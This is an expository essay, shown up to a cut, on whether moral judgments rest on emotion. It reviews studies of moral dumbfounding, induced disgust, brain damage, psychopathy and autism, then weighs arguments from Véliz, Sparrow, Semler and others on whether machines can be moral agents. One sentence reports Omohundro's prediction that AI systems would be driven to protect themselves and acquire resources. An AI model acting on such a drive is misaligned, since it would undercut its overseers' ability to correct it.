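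These criteria may be too strict. A person who picks a reason from a list, or agrees with one when asked, may never have thought of it before, in which case it can't have produced her judgment. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Just wrong?* that the criteria wrongly exclude people at a rate of 50 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for their own criteria. They counted as dumbfounded only people who chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". About half of 42 Chinese students and about half of 181 Indian participants did so for at least one of four stories.

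So dumbfounding does seem to happen, though less often than Haidt first suggested. Its connection to emotion is less clear. In the Indian sample, 18 percent were dumbfounded about incest, but 26 percent were about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, a dilemma people are supposed to reason about. People also struggle to explain judgments that aren't moral. Fluent English speakers can hear that "a red big ball" is wrong, and hardly any can say why, but we don't conclude that their judgment is based on emotion. *Just wrong?* and a related paper, *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing them, and so never learn any reasons.

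One further result does favor Haidt's view that judgment comes before reasoning. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Fredrik Björklund reported that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts. This suggests that people used effortful reasoning to justify their judgments, not to make them. But the judgments could still have come from earlier reasoning. Cordelia Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that some automatic judgments result from past moral reasoning that has become habitual.

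Haidt also cites a 1993 study in which he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their moral judgments better than their answers about whether it harmed anyone. But the act may have bothered them because they thought it was wrong. When rationalists found that opponents of abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, Haidt made the same objection, that the belief might be a result of the opposition.

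### Making people feel disgusted

To show that feelings cause moral judgments, a researcher has to produce the feeling and see whether the judgment changes. Disgust is well suited to this because a bad smell can disgust someone who isn't thinking about morality, whereas anger usually involves the thought that someone has done wrong.

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt published the first such experiment in 2005. They hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often", and then gave them short descriptions of wrongdoing. People judged the same acts more harshly when the description contained their word. In a follow-up, they added a story about a student council representative who tries to pick discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Some people whose word appeared in it found him suspicious. But the average rating stayed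 close to the "not at all wrong" end of the scale, so disgust did not make an innocent act seem wrong to most people.

Other researchers used a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, and a film scene in which a man searches a revolting toilet for his drugs to disgust people. Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave people a bitter drink, and these participants also judged more harshly.

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) collected every experiment of this kind they could find, published or not, with 5,102 participants in total. They measured effects with d, the difference between the disgusted group's average score and the other group's, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

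| Experiments included | Number | Effect of disgust (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All, on judgments of wrongdoing | 50 | 0.11 |
| Published only | 31 | 0.17 |
| Unpublished only | 19 | 0.03 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | 31, plus 10 estimated | −0.01 |
| All, on judgments of innocent acts | 13 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.11 accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's judgments. The correction in the fourth row allows for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave other results unpublished. The last row comes from few studies, and the unpublished ones showed no reliable effect, so it is weaker evidence than it may look.

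Even the small effect may not be due to disgust. Someone filling in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and viewers may feel contempt for the man in the toilet scene. In both cases, people would already disapprove of someone before they reached the moral questions. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper bound on the effect of disgust.

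Researchers had found larger effects of disgust for tastes and smells than for pictures, which made an earlier experiment with a bitter drink worth repeating. *Effect of disgust on judgments of moral wrongness* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2022) is the project record for that experiment, which several laboratories repeated together. The journal report, published in 2020, covered 11 samples and 1,137 people, compared with 57 in the original, and the bitter drink had no reliable effect. Some researchers had suggested that disgust affects moral judgments only in people who pay close attention to their own bodies. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two studies of this idea, with 1,412 people, which found neither a general effect nor one that depended on bodily attention.

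*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) describes the debate about disgust and moral judgment as unresolved, partly because researchers don't agree on whether people who call a fraud "disgusting" feel physical disgust or are only using a strong word. If they do feel it, the judgment may have caused the feeling, which a rationalist has no reason to deny.

The philosopher Joshua May relies heavily on the weakness of these effects in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that people make moral judgments mainly by reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, about questions like whether someone suffered and whether anyone intended it. On his view, emotions can help by drawing our attention to the relevant facts, but a feeling that carries no information about the act barely affects our judgment of it.

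May is right that these experiments are poor evidence for sentimentalism, but they are not strong evidence against it. They test only one unusual cause of moral judgment, feelings about something other than the act being judged. A sentimentalist who thinks that Ana condemns a thief out of anger means anger at the thief, and no one predicted that anger at the weather would have the same effect. Landy and Goodwin themselves say that feelings they did not measure might have most of the influence on moral judgment.

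### Brain scans and brain damage

In a 2001 study, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made moral judgments. In one of the dilemmas, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of switching the trolley but not of pushing the man, although either choice kills one person to save five. Greene thought that the idea of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, and that the idea of throwing a switch doesn't.

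In two experiments with nine people each, Greene's group used 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal", like the bridge, some were "impersonal", like the switch, and some were not moral at all. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a feeling first.

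The samples were tiny. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the answers and found that the delay came from only a few dilemmas, in which almost everyone quickly rejected an outrageous proposal. The brain areas that Greene's group linked to emotion are also active when people remember their past or think about other people's minds, and someone who imagines pushing a man off a bridge is probably doing some of that. Even if the activity was emotional, a scan cannot show whether the emotion produced the judgment or followed it.

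Studies of brain damage are better evidence about causes. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps to connect emotion with decisions. People with this damage typically show little guilt or compassion. The researchers compared the six with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. In one dilemma, you are hiding from enemy soldiers, and the only way to keep a crying baby from giving everyone away is to smother it. The six patients approved of harms like this much more often than the others did. They gave normal answers to impersonal dilemmas and to personal ones in which the harm was plainly selfish.

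This suggests that emotion normally contributes to our condemnation of some harmful acts. But the patients still made moral judgments, and most of those judgments were the same as everyone else's. If every judgment that an act is wrong required a normal emotional response, the patients should have had trouble with all such judgments. A sentimentalist can reply that their emotions were impaired but not absent. In another study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage were more likely than others to reject an insultingly small share of a sum of money, which looks like anger.

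Antonio Damasio, a neurologist, described a more dramatic case in *Descartes' Error* (1994). A patient he called Elliot had lost tissue in the same region when surgeons removed a tumor. His intelligence was intact, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through terrible decisions. Pictures of disasters no longer upset him, and he knew that they once would have. Yet in the laboratory, he could think of several ways to handle a social problem and predict the consequences of each, and he did well on Kohlberg's moral dilemmas. After listing the options in one test, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

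Elliot's case shows fairly clearly that emotion helps people decide, because without it he could see the options but not settle on one. The case is often cited as proof that we need emotion to reason, but it seems to suggest that we don't need emotion to make moral judgments, since he could still say what was right. In 2003, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients like him make sincere moral judgments without being moved to act on them, and so refute motivational internalism. An internalist can answer that Elliot was discussing other people's problems in a laboratory, which doesn't show that he ever judged, in his own life, that he must not do what he was about to do.

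Elliot's childhood had also been normal. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole and showed no remorse. Unlike Elliot, they reasoned about moral dilemmas as children do, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Two cases can't establish much, and early damage may disrupt other kinds of learning. But the contrast with Elliot is what we'd expect if people need emotion to acquire moral understanding and can then keep much of it after the emotion fades.

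### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths lack guilt and concern for others, and often treat them callously. Many are articulate and of normal intelligence. If they understand morality as well as anyone, then it seems people can make moral judgments without the usual moral emotions.

In 1995, James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions, using a method that psychologists had used on children. Small children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. They treat the first rule as moral and the second as a convention. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of British secure hospitals. Only the other inmates drew the distinction. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an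 act was wrong. Blair proposed that children learn the distinction because they find the sight of someone in distress unpleasant, and that psychopaths lack this reaction.

Oddly, the psychopaths in Blair's study treated talking in class as seriously wrong, whether or not it was allowed, rather than treating hitting as a mere convention. Blair suspected that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, as inmates hoping for release might.

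Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) designed a test in which prisoners could not make themselves look good by calling every act wrong. They told 109 prisoners that other people had judged exactly half of the acts on a list to be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones those were. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, though some specific traits, including a lack of emotion, were associated with slightly worse performance. In a meta-analysis of many studies, Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) found only a weak relation between psychopathy and moral judgment, with correlations between about 0.1 and 0.2. They concluded that psychopaths do not have a pronounced general deficit in moral judgment.

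That is evidence against the view that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. But the prisoners in the 2012 study could have succeeded by predicting what other people think, as an atheist can tell you which acts the Church regards as sins. This is the familiar dispute about the amoralist. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, point out that internalists often say that psychopaths make moral judgments only in the "inverted commas" sense, meaning that they report what others consider wrong, whereas externalists say that psychopaths make real moral judgments and don't care about them. More accurate tests would not settle this, because both sides can accept every result and still disagree about whether a psychopath's correct answer expresses a real moral judgment.

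Psychopaths don't provide a clear test of rationalism either. Many are impulsive, learn poorly from punishment, and overlook important information when they are concentrating on something else. May argues that such problems could explain whatever is wrong with their moral judgments. If so, they have defects in both feeling and reasoning, and we can't tell from their failures which one matters.

### Autism and concern for reasons

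The Australian philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks a comparison with autism can help. Her argument, in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), runs roughly as follows:

1. Autistic people and psychopaths both have impaired empathy.
2. Many autistic people are nonetheless conscientious moral agents, and psychopaths aren't.
3. So a lack of empathy is not what keeps psychopaths from being moral agents.
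4. What many autistic people have and psychopaths lack is a concern to find out what they have reason to do, and to do it.

Kennett drew on accounts by and about autistic adults. Some describe using observation and explicit rules to work out what other people pick up without effort, and taking great care not to hurt anyone or treat anyone unfairly. She thinks they are close to the person Kant had in mind, who helps others because he recognizes that he should. Psychopaths, by contrast, can be very good at reading people and use that skill to exploit them.

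The main difficulty is that "empathy" covers at least two abilities: working out what another person thinks or feels, and being troubled when that person suffers. Autistic people often have trouble with the first, though they vary greatly. They don't seem in general to lack the second, and many are distressed when they discover that they have hurt someone. In 1996, Blair found that autistic children, even those who failed standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs, distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. Psychopaths have roughly the opposite profile. This pattern is a problem for the theory that morality depends on skill at imagining other people's minds, but a sentimentalist can still hold that it depends on concern for their suffering, because autistic people may well have that concern.

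Even if Kennett is right that a concern for reasons sustains some people's morality without sympathy, Humeans will say that this concern is itself a desire. On their view, someone who is dismayed to learn that he has been unfair cares about fairness. The philosopher Victoria McGeer suggested that a strong attachment to order may do for some autistic people what sympathy does for others. Kennett's examples count against the claim that everyone needs empathy, but the people in them still care about something. An expressivist who takes moral judgments to be plans or accepted norms could allow that a person with firm principles and little sympathy makes moral judgments.

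### Sentimentalists who use the evidence

Two philosophers have built versions of sentimentalism on findings like these. Jesse Prinz, one of the researchers behind the bitter drink experiment, argues in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) that moral judgments contain emotions. On his view, a person who thinks stealing is wrong has a lasting disposition to feel bad about it, such as anger when others steal and guilt when she does. She can have this disposition while feeling nothing at the moment, so his view allows for calm moral judgments. Prinz cites dumbfounding, the disgust experiments and psychopathy in support. The later results have therefore weakened his case, though they don't count against the dispositions he thinks matter.

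Shaun Nichols gives emotion a smaller role in *Sentimental Rules* (2004), arguing that ordinary moral judgment requires both a set of rules about harm and an emotional reaction to suffering. The reaction alone isn't enough, because we are upset when an earthquake injures a child but don't think the earthquake did anything wrong. He also thinks a rule with no feeling behind it would seem to us like a convention, such as the rule against talking in class.

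If that is right, then adding emotion to a rule of etiquette should make it seem more like a moral rule. Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. They tended to say that this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, and people who are not easily disgusted were less likely to say so. But his explanation may not be the best one. According to Landy and Goodwin, Royzman and two colleagues found in 2009 that people's moral judgments about a guest who spits into a napkin depended more on whether they thought it had affected someone badly than on how disgusting they found it. Diners may reasonably think that a guest who spits at the table has spoiled their meal.

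### Why causes don't settle meaning

A much better experiment than any of these would use a pill that removes all of a person's emotions for a day without affecting her intelligence or memory. Suppose Ana takes it and, for the whole day, judges nothing to be wrong. She watches a thief snatch an old man's wallet and describes the theft accurately, but has no moral opinion about it.

Emotivism, moral realism and subjectivism all predict the same behavior from Ana, but they explain it differently. An emotivist would say that she can't judge the theft wrong because that would be disapproving of it, and she can't disapprove of anything. A moral realist could say that we notice wrongness through our feelings, and that Ana has lost this ability for the day, just as a person in a dark room can't see colors. We take "the ball is red" to state a fact, not just express a visual experience, even though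 people who couldn't see would never have come to say it. A subjectivist could say that Ana still understands what "wrong" means, but has checked her feelings and found no disapproval to report.

Prinz believes that emotions cause moral judgments and are part of them, which is close to the strongest psychological claim a sentimentalist could make. Yet he is not an emotivist. He thinks that "stealing is wrong" can be true, because it ascribes to stealing the property of arousing certain sentiments in the speaker. Accepting his psychology therefore doesn't settle whether his account of the sentence or Ayer's is correct.

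Now suppose the pill has the opposite result. Ana feels nothing all day but calmly says that the theft was wrong, gives sensible reasons, and reports the thief to the police. This would count heavily against the view that each moral judgment is a feeling. An emotivist could reply that Ana was only repeating the kind of thing she says on other days, but that would be hard to maintain if she reached sound verdicts about new cases. The result would be weaker evidence against an expressivist view like Gibbard's, because Ana may still accept norms against stealing and plan to follow them. Prinz could say that she kept her dispositions and the pill only stopped them from showing. So this kind of evidence can refute a theory that treats moral judgments as felt emotions, but it has much less force against theories that treat them as attitudes Ana need not feel.

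Even that result would not refute the claim about meaning, since "wrong", like "with my condolences", could by convention express a feeling the speaker doesn't have. Evidence about what "wrong" means has to come from how people use the word and what they think it commits them to. In 2008, the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people whether various statements were true, false or matters of opinion, and whether two people who disagreed about one could both be right. Participants treated the claim that it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday almost like a scientific fact, and very differently from a taste in music. They were much more likely to say that claims about abortion were matters of opinion.

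This gives cognitivists some encouragement, since many people evidently think they are stating facts when they condemn bank robbery. But people can use a word correctly all their lives and still be wrong about how it works, and a quasi-realist expects them to talk about moral truth anyway. People's answers have to be weighed together with evidence from logic, such as the father's argument about the cat, which is valid whatever he feels when he makes it.

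## How is the view used to argue that machines cannot be ethical agents?

Suppose Ben asks an office chatbot whether he may take a box of pens home, and it answers, "No. That would be stealing, and stealing is wrong." Many people would say the chatbot has made no moral judgment, because it feels nothing about stealing. They could be relying on an argument about what moral claims express, what moves people to act on their judgments, or what it takes to understand suffering. Only the argument about expression depends on emotivism.

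### The argument from expression

1. A sincere moral claim expresses a feeling that the speaker has.
2. Machines have no feelings.
3. Therefore, machines cannot make sincere moral claims.

This argument is valid as long as "feeling" means the same thing in both premises. Later expressivists think that moral claims express plans or accepted norms, which a person need not feel. Anyone who relies on their theories must show that machines have no attitudes, not just that a chatbot never gets angry. An emotivist who insists on felt emotion avoids this problem, but has to explain how Ana can sincerely and calmly condemn a theft she read about years ago.

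The conclusion also doesn't imply that the chatbot's sentence is meaningless. On Stevenson's account of emotive meaning, "stealing" keeps its emotive force whatever produces the sentence, and Ben may well put the pens back. Nor is the chatbot insincere in the way a hypocrite is, since a hypocrite has other attitudes to hide. It is more like a shop sign that reads "Shoplifting is theft". The sign has no attitudes, but customers take it to express the owner's disapproval. An emotivist could say that the chatbot similarly expresses the attitudes of the company that trained it, though this is less convincing when Ben asks about a case that nobody at the company has considered.

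Philosophers who argue that machines cannot be ethical agents tend not to rely on emotivism. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists six published arguments that machines cannot be moral agents without consciousness. As Semler describes them, these arguments are based on such things as intentionality, deliberation and understanding, and none assumes that moral claims express feelings. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, rejects the idea that ethics is "just a matter of opinion". If it were, he says, any choice would be as good as any other, and nobody would struggle with a moral dilemma. An emotivist can reply that "any choice is as good as any other" is itself a moral claim, which emotivists can reject. But Sparrow's conclusion about machines clearly doesn't come from emotivism.

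### The argument from motivation

1. Anyone who judges an act wrong is at least somewhat moved not to do it.
2. Nothing moves a machine.
3. Therefore, machines do not judge acts wrong.

The first premise is motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments are necessarily connected to motivation. If it is true, the chatbot may resemble a psychopath who labels acts correctly but doesn't care about them. The argument needs the strict version, in which every moral judgment motivates whoever makes it. The possibility of an amoralist, who makes moral judgments without being motivated by them, threatens that version. If moral judgments only have to motivate the normal members of a community, nothing obviously prevents a chatbot from being one of the exceptions.

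The second premise is doubtful too, since engineers routinely describe machines as having goals. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) considers the objection that advanced machines would have something like drives. Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AI systems would be "highly motivated" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so would help them achieve their goals. Véliz thinks the word "drive" is misleading. A hungry person feels a pull to eat, whereas a program does what its designers built it to do, perhaps in ways they didn't foresee.

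Véliz calls her view of moral motivation Humean, but as Semler notes, contemporary Humeans usually define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. If being moved means having such a state, a machine might be moved. If it means feeling a pull, then the first premise means that nobody judges stealing wrong without feeling pulled away from it, which is much harder to believe. The argument looks strong only if we use the looser meaning for people and the stricter one for machines.

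Semler also points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for the sake of their own pleasure. If Ana can help a stranger because it is right, and not for the pleasure of helping, then the pleasure seems unnecessary. But this doesn't show that people can act without any feeling at all. A woman who pulls a child out of a river isn't trying to feel good, but alarm and concern may still be what move her to act.

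Véliz also argues that machines lack moral motives because they can't question their goals. She describes the algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. They search the poorest postal codes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, and they never question whether it is right to prey on such people. A chess program that thought chess was frivolous could switch itself off in protest, but none does.

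Véliz argues that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but it fits language models less well, since people regularly give them reasons and their answers often change as a result. Véliz could reply that a reason is just more input to a language model, because nothing matters to it. Her objection would then be that machines don't feel, rather than that they can't change course.

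### What an engineer could hope to build

Frank and Klincewicz ask what an engineer would have to assume to build a machine that makes moral judgments. If moral realism is true, the engineer can hope to build something like a microscope, which detects moral facts people miss. For example, people tend to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows, and a machine might not make this mistake. But it would be hard to check whether the machine worked. If it recommended something monstrous, we could only compare its answer with our own principles and our judgments about other cases, which it was supposed to improve on.

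An anti-realist thinks a moral microscope would have nothing to look at. According to Frank and Klincewicz, she can expect a machine only to do what people do when they form moral judgments. They compare such a machine to a weather model, which makes predictions from measurements and could also issue warnings such as "do not go outside". They admit that they have simplified the choice between realism and anti-realism, and they leave out some possibilities. For instance, if subjectivism is true, a machine that studied someone's reactions closely might tell them which of their own moral claims are true.

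The weather comparison also poses a problem for anyone who thinks moral judgments are feelings, because a program that simulates disapproval may not disapprove of anything, just as a simulated storm leaves the ground dry. Frank and Klincewicz distinguish a strong project, which aims to create real beliefs and desires in a machine, from a weak one, which aims only to copy some human abilities. Only the strong project could produce what an emotivist would call a moral judgment.

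They then work out which assumptions would make the engineer's job easiest.

| Easier to build on | Harder to build on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-realism | Realism | The machine need not detect moral facts |
| Cognitivism | Non-cognitivism | Programs already handle sentences and symbols, but nobody knows how to program the felt quality of fear or happiness |
| Externalism | Internalism | The machine has to tell right from wrong, but need not care about it |

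Frank and Klincewicz say that the internalist's task is "an order-of-magnitude more difficult" than the externalist's. They also note that few philosophers hold all three of the easier views. The closest match is a kind of fictionalism, which holds that our moral claims are mistaken but worth making for practical reasons. So the easiest machine to build would produce untrue moral sentences that give it no inclination to act.

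They acknowledge that a theory isn't more likely to be true because it is easier to build on. Their reason for avoiding non-cognitivism applies much better to emotivism than to Gibbard's later theory. Programs that make plans have existed for decades, so if moral judgments are a kind of plan, as that theory holds, the felt quality of emotions may not be the obstacle to machines making them.

### The argument from sentience

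Sentience is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Some philosophers argue that moral agents need it in order to understand what they do to others:

1. A moral agent must understand what it is to hurt or help someone.
2. Only a being that has felt pain or pleasure can understand this.
3. Machines feel neither.
4. Therefore, machines are not moral agents.

None of the premises is about what moral sentences mean, so a moral realist could accept them all.

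In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, Torrance discusses a version of this argument that he calls the organic view. According to this view, sentience depends on how living things organize and maintain themselves, so computers are unlikely to be sentient however much information they process, and without sentience they can't exercise the "empathic rationality" that moral agency requires. Torrance says the view may be wrong but that people working on machine ethics should take it seriously.

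Véliz argues for a similar conclusion using zombies, which philosophers imagine as creatures with bodies and behavior just like ours but no experiences. Suppose a zombie is standing on your foot, you ask it to move because it is hurting you, and it does. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping likewise has no idea how aching arms feel, so it treats the heavy bags only as an instruction. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with a number attached to each.

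Véliz doesn't think a moral agent must have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor, because she knows what pain is like. But Véliz thinks a being with no experience of pain couldn't identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. She concludes that any explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, one that works out what to do from ethical considerations, would have to be a full ethical agent.

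The argument is valid, but it establishes only what machines are like now. Véliz admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they do feel. She suspects that feeling requires a body something like ours, with a heart that beats faster when we are excited. She also allows that robots may one day be sentient, in which case her argument would no longer count against them.

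Semler disputes the second premise. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what it is like to be an octopus. A person who has sometimes been sad may be badly mistaken if she assumes she therefore understands depression. In both cases, we seem to learn more by studying others than by drawing on our own experience. A machine could learn what causes pain, how hard people try to avoid it, and how it affects their lives. It might then be able to explain in its own words why an act was wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. The philosopher Alison Hills counts these among the abilities that moral understanding requires, and Semler argues that none of them requires consciousness.

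However, the people in Semler's examples have all felt something. Perhaps we had to feel pain ourselves before we could learn that an octopus's pain matters. Semler admits that it is partly speculation to say a being with no experience at all could understand morality.

Semler describes an analogy that Raffaele Rodogno uses to support the second premise. A blind woman has a device that identifies the frequency of the light reflected by whatever she touches. She can correctly call tomatoes red, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why some colors are calming, because that depends on what they look like. He thinks someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even how it affects their brains. Whatever she is missing, it would be odd to deny that she has the concept of red.

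A machine that can't feel pain may still lack an understanding that matters more in ethics than in talk about tomatoes. If pain is bad because of how it feels, then a being that doesn't know how pain feels can know that it is bad without fully knowing why. It would be like a student who has learned from a reliable teacher that a theorem is true but can't follow the proof. The student still believes the theorem and can use it to solve problems. So the argument from sentience gives us some reason to think that machines couldn't fully understand their moral judgments, but much less reason to think that they couldn't make any.

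Véliz uses psychopaths to show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Since psychopaths can feel pain, she says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that guilt and compassion may also be necessary. She also cites evidence that more callous psychopaths tend to be less sensitive to pain. But psychopathy is only weakly related to moral judgment, so psychopaths are a questionable example of people who can't appreciate morality.

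Her argument about responsibility is stronger. Locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom. She worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame for the harm they do. That is a good reason to keep blaming those people, but it doesn't show that algorithms make no moral judgments. An employer can be responsible for what an employee does even though the employee is also a moral agent.

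### Advice from someone with no life

Sparrow bases his argument on the work of the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Adam's father will probably live for another ten years in reduced health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. The father is a philosopher who taught that we should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam can't decide, so he consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

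Sparrow expects us to find Adam foolish for consulting an app about a moral decision. Nobody would object to his using an app to calculate his mortgage payments, because it doesn't matter who does a calculation. A moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, and if Adam later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision, not for the app's advice. We also judge moral advice partly by who gives it. Someone who has faced the same choice can say things that would be empty coming from a glib stranger. Sparrow remarks that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when it appears on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could give its words this weight.

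Adam does seem foolish, but he would seem just as foolish if he had obeyed a human professor without thinking, and nobody would infer that the professor had made no moral judgment. The glib stranger makes moral judgments too, even if they aren't worth much. So Sparrow's points about responsibility and authority are reasons not to hand moral decisions over to machines, but they don't show that machines can't be moral.

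Sparrow's argument relies on remorse. He thinks that a machine's decisions aren't decisions *for it*, because we can't make sense of guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. This makes emotion essential to ethics, though not because moral claims express emotion. Sparrow adds that we could attribute remorse to a machine only if its face and body were expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from fake. He thinks that no amount of output from a machine could remove our doubts about what is happening inside it.

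### Would the appearance of emotion be enough?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh was more hopeful about outward signs of emotion. In 2010, he argued that if morality depends on emotions, robots don't seem able to be moral, since they have no consciousness or feelings. Engineers could give them rules to follow, but he called such robots "psychopathic" and thought they would be dangerous. He suggested that engineers might one day build robots that learn to *appear* to have emotions, and so appear to be fully moral. He thought relying on appearances would be less of a problem than it seems, because people do so with each other too. For example, when Ben winces and apologizes, Ana treats him as sorry, even though she can't look into his mind.

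But Ana can learn something from Ben's wince because people who wince usually feel bad. A robot's wince would have a different explanation if engineers had designed the robot to wince. Looking sorry wouldn't make the robot safe, either. Some human psychopaths are charming and good at pretending to care, which makes them more dangerous. A robot that looked sorry would be an improvement only if it also behaved better. Coeckelbergh may be right that people would accept such robots as part of their moral lives, but it wouldn't follow that the robots made moral judgments.

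### Why people object to machines deciding

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people object to machines making moral decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. In each of the first four, about 240 people read about a decision made by either a human or a computer, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or computer to make such decisions.

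| Decision | Result described | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist | It misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and missile studies, the human and the computer made the same choice with the same result. People still preferred a human, even when the decision turned out well, so they weren't just assuming that the computer would choose worse.

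Bigman and Gray also asked how well each decision-maker could think and plan, and how much it could feel. In the parole study, the computer scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while a human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for much of people's opposition to the computer. Feeling accounted for more of the opposition in the missile study, but thinking accounted for more in the parole study.

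These results don't establish that people object *because* the machine can't feel. The same people gave all the ratings, and someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding may rate it low on everything. A better test is to make the machine seem more emotional and see whether people object less. *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*, a summary of the research from Ethical Systems, reports that people found a machine with an expressive voice that claimed to have emotions just as unqualified as one that spoke robotically. Expertise helped a little, since people slightly preferred an expert machine to an average doctor. But 32 percent opposed letting a machine even advise a human who would make the final decision.

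Later research suggests other reasons for the distrust. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* found that people expect these advisers to favor the greatest good overall, and distrust advisers who do. So some people may worry about what a machine would recommend rather than whether it feels anything. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that people generally saw less moral agency in an AI than in a human driver, but that the difference disappeared when both followed a moral rule and saved the person inside the car.

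People who object to a machine making a decision may still believe that it makes moral judgments. Ana wouldn't want a stranger to decide whether her father has an operation, even though the stranger can tell right from wrong.

### Judging and acting rightly

Even if one of the arguments succeeds and machines make no moral judgments, they may still be able to do the right thing. If a hospital computer blocks a prescription because the dose would be fatal, it does what a good pharmacist would have done. Véliz accepts that moral zombies could give to charity, protect vulnerable people and respect rights, and could also betray and hurt people. Sparrow agrees that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect.

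Such a machine couldn't act rightly *for moral reasons*. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve moral praise only if they act for the very reasons that make the act right. If Ben returns a lost wallet only because a police officer is watching, he does the right thing but deserves no praise. The hospital computer deserves none either, though the patient is as safe as if it had acted for moral reasons.

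We need a further premise to show that machines without feelings would behave badly. Coeckelbergh assumed that robots without emotions would be dangerous, but emotions can also make people behave worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might act more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

Véliz expects machines to go wrong because programmers can give them only rough substitutes for morality. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. The robot would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but she couldn't foresee every case that needs one. This is a good objection to writing ethics as a list of rules, but as Semler says in reply to a similar argument, it concerns how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.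 A machine that had learned from many examples might recognize, without a written exception, that vaccinating a crying child is fine. This would seem to depend on how well it had learned, not on whether it felt anything.

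## Can a machine be ethical by reasoning without feeling?

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, argued in 2007 that a machine can be ethical by reasoning without feeling. They worked on machine ethics, the attempt to make machines behave ethically towards people, and built two small systems to show that it was possible. Language models have since surpassed those systems, but the Andersons' argument doesn't depend on how a machine works.

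### Acting rightly without being responsible

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

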